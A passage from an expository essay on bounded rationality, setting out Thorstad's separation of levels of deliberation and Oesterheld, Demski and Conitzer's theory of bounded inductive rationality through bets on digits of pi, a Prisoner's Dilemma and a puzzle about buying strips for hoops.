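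His own solution is to judge each level separately. An action is rational if it has the highest expected utility among the available actions. A way of deliberating is rational if it has the highest expected utility among ways of deliberating, with effort counted against them. Neither verdict determines the other. In Thorstad's *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn*, a security manager named Gertrude has seventeen hours of video of a customer. The first hour contains extremely convincing evidence that the customer is a shoplifter, but Gertrude watches all seventeen. Her belief is rational, but she reached it wastefully. Loeb, who is mildly curious whether Mainz has more inhabitants than Lübeck, thinks of two dozen facts that all favour Mainz and stops. Unluckily, his evidence as a whole favours Lübeck. He inquired sensibly but reached a belief that his evidence doesn't support.

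The regress is then harmless. A person faces several decision problems at once, each with its own solution, and no solution depends on first solving the problem at the next level up. She probably faces only the first few problems, because at higher levels she has no real options. At the second level, people rely largely on feelings, such as the feeling that an answer is right, so they don't need a theory of their own thinking.

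This removes the regress, but whether a choice is rational still depends on which probabilities we use to calculate expected utility. If we use the pupil's own credences, buying the short strip has the highest expected utility, so we have no grounds to criticise her purchase. If we use classical probabilities, her purchase is irrational, but so is any choice that depends on missing a theorem, however remote. Thorstad's separation of levels specifies what to evaluate, but we still need an account of what credence a person should have before she has done the mathematics.

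Judging methods by their results on a single problem would not help either. The best method for this hoop is to buy the long strip without calculating, just as the quickest way to classify 107 correctly is to answer "prime" for every number. Russell and his colleagues therefore developed a standard called bounded optimality, under which an agent should use the best program from some set of programs with limited resources. Over a range of hoops, a program that always picks the long strip will do worse than one that multiplies. But finding the best program is hard in general, and whoever looks for it also has limited resources for reasoning.

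### Hypotheses that make promises

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) ask how an agent should learn from an endless sequence of decision problems. They don't try to say how it should make a single decision, because they hold that no theory could determine the odds at which we should bet on Goldbach's conjecture tomorrow.

In each round, the agent chooses from a finite set of options, estimates the reward it will get, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It aims only for the current round's reward, and it never learns what reward the other options would have given. A hypothesis is a rule that, in each round, recommends an option and gives the reward to expect from it. The set of hypotheses might be all the rules that a computer can run within some time limit.

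A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two requirements:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have good reason to reject it. The agent must have tested the hypothesis by doing what it recommends, and the hypothesis's record (the rewards in those tests minus the rewards it promised) must sink without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

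Either requirement would be nearly empty alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, whatever it chooses, and an agent that always estimates 1 never hears a better promise. Together they rule out a good deal, as bets on π show. In round *t*, suppose the agent can take a known sum *x*, which varies from round to round, or a ticket that pays the 2^*t*-th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. A Bayesian should compute the digit, which soon becomes hopeless. Oesterheld and colleagues reason as follows, assuming that nobody with the agent's computing power can predict these digits better than chance:

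1. One hypothesis always recommends the known sum and promises exactly *x*. Its record is always 0 and never sinks, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate is at least *x*.
2. Another always recommends the ticket and promises 0.49. In 1,000 tests the ticket pays about 500, which is 10 more than the promise, so this record doesn't sink either. The same goes for 0.499 and so on, and the agent's estimate eventually stays above any figure below 0.5.
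3. The agent doesn't overestimate, so its average reward must keep up with the larger of *x* and 0.5.
4. It can manage this only by taking the ticket when *x* is below 0.5 and the known sum when *x* is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

A hypothesis that recommends the ticket and promises 0.7 loses about 0.2 per test, so the agent may reject it. More generally, if an option's rewards are pseudorandom, the agent learns to earn at least their stated means. Pseudorandom here means that no efficient rule can pick out rounds in which the rewards average more or less than those means. Similarly, if an option provably and recognisably pays at least a certain amount, the agent's average reward will come to match that amount, so no bookmaker can keep taking its money for ever.

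To show that such agents exist, Oesterheld and colleagues construct one that holds an auction among its hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its current wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that exaggerates loses its wealth and therefore its influence. Each hypothesis also receives small allowances that add up to infinity over time, so it eventually gets another chance, but the total handed out per round shrinks towards zero. The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. Otherwise a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in every round, recommend something else and promise the maximum reward, and the agent would never test it.

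### Agents in each other's environment

Omniscience can also be contradictory. Suppose an agent can take either a certain 0.5 or an offer that pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the 0.5 in this situation, and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent knows what its program will choose. If it knows that it will take the 0.5, the offer is worth 1 and it should take the offer. If it knows that it will take the offer, the offer is worth 0 and it should take the 0.5. So no agent here can both know its choice beforehand and choose the best option. The kind of agent that Oesterheld and colleagues describe learns to take the 0.5 in nearly every round, because the offer pays 0 whenever the agent takes it.

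Games raise the same difficulty, since each player tries to work out what the other will do. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 0.7 if they cooperate and 0.3 if they defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player can guarantee itself 0.3 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two agents of the kind they propose can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives both more than they can guarantee themselves, including nearly constant cooperation. Several standard learning methods always end in defection in this game.

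The proof constructs a suitable pair of agents that usually cooperate and estimate their reward at, say, 0.5. The hypothesis "defect and get 1" promises more, so they have to test it, but they do so only in rare rounds when the other player is also defecting. It then earns 0.3, far less than it promised. If the timing of the tests were unrelated to the other player's behaviour, defecting would usually earn 1. A more modest hypothesis, such as "defect and get 0.6", would then earn more than it promised on average, and the agents couldn't keep rejecting it. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is compatible with this kind of rationality, but other pairs that meet the same requirements hardly ever cooperate.

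### Is it enough to choose well?

The result on guaranteed rewards also covers the strips. Suppose the woman buys strips for one hoop after another, of various widths up to 71 cm, always at the same prices. On a scale from 0 to 1, her reward is 0.6 if the short strip reaches, 0.5 if she buys the long one, and 0 if she ends up paying for both. One hypothesis multiplies the width by π, recommends the cheaper strip that reaches, and predicts the reward it will bring. Its predictions are always correct, so she must come to do as well as it does, which means the share of rounds in which she buys the wrong strip must shrink to zero. The pupil's hypothesis, that the short strip always reaches, predicts 0.6 but earns 0 on every hoop wider than about 66.8 cm. She has to keep testing it on such hoops for ever, but can do so less and less often.

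The theory does not account for the effort of calculating. The auction runs every current hypothesis, including those that multiply by π, before the agent follows any of them. One could add "calculate first" as an option and deduct 0.5 from the money she saves, and over many purchases she would learn whether calculating first leaves her better off. But the theory does not determine what she should do for the first hoop, because its guarantees, like those of logical induction, hold only in the long run.

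Bets on digits of π test explicit ignorance, and the strips test implicit ignorance. The theory handles both the same way, without attributing any mathematical belief to the agent. It needs no set of worlds, so the problem of closure doesn't arise. The woman can buy the right strips by multiplying by π or by comparing each width with 66.8 cm, and the theory treats these methods as equally good. By contrast, the approach that gave the calculation a value of 0.5 relied on her credence in a mathematical consequence of what she knew, so it still needs a theory of belief that avoids omniscience.

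Leaving belief unspecified is an advantage for anyone building an agent, because an agent that chooses well doesn't also need an account of what it believes. We can even infer something like a credence from its behaviour. If it prefers the ticket to any sum below 0.5 and prefers any sum above 0.5 to the ticket, Ramsey's method would assign it credence 0.5 that the digit is 1.

We use beliefs to explain how a person's success at one task carries over to another, and the theory leaves this out. Suppose that after years of faultless purchases a customer asks the woman how far it is round a 70 cm hoop. If she has been multiplying by π, she can answer at once. If she has been comparing widths with 66.8 cm, she may have no idea. Both histories satisfy the two requirements, and even if she faced an endless series of such questions, she would only have to get the answers right eventually. We would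 ordinarily say that in the first case she believed something about circumferences all along. Using the theory to answer the puzzle about belief would evade the puzzle, but Oesterheld and colleagues claim only to have a theory of rational choice.
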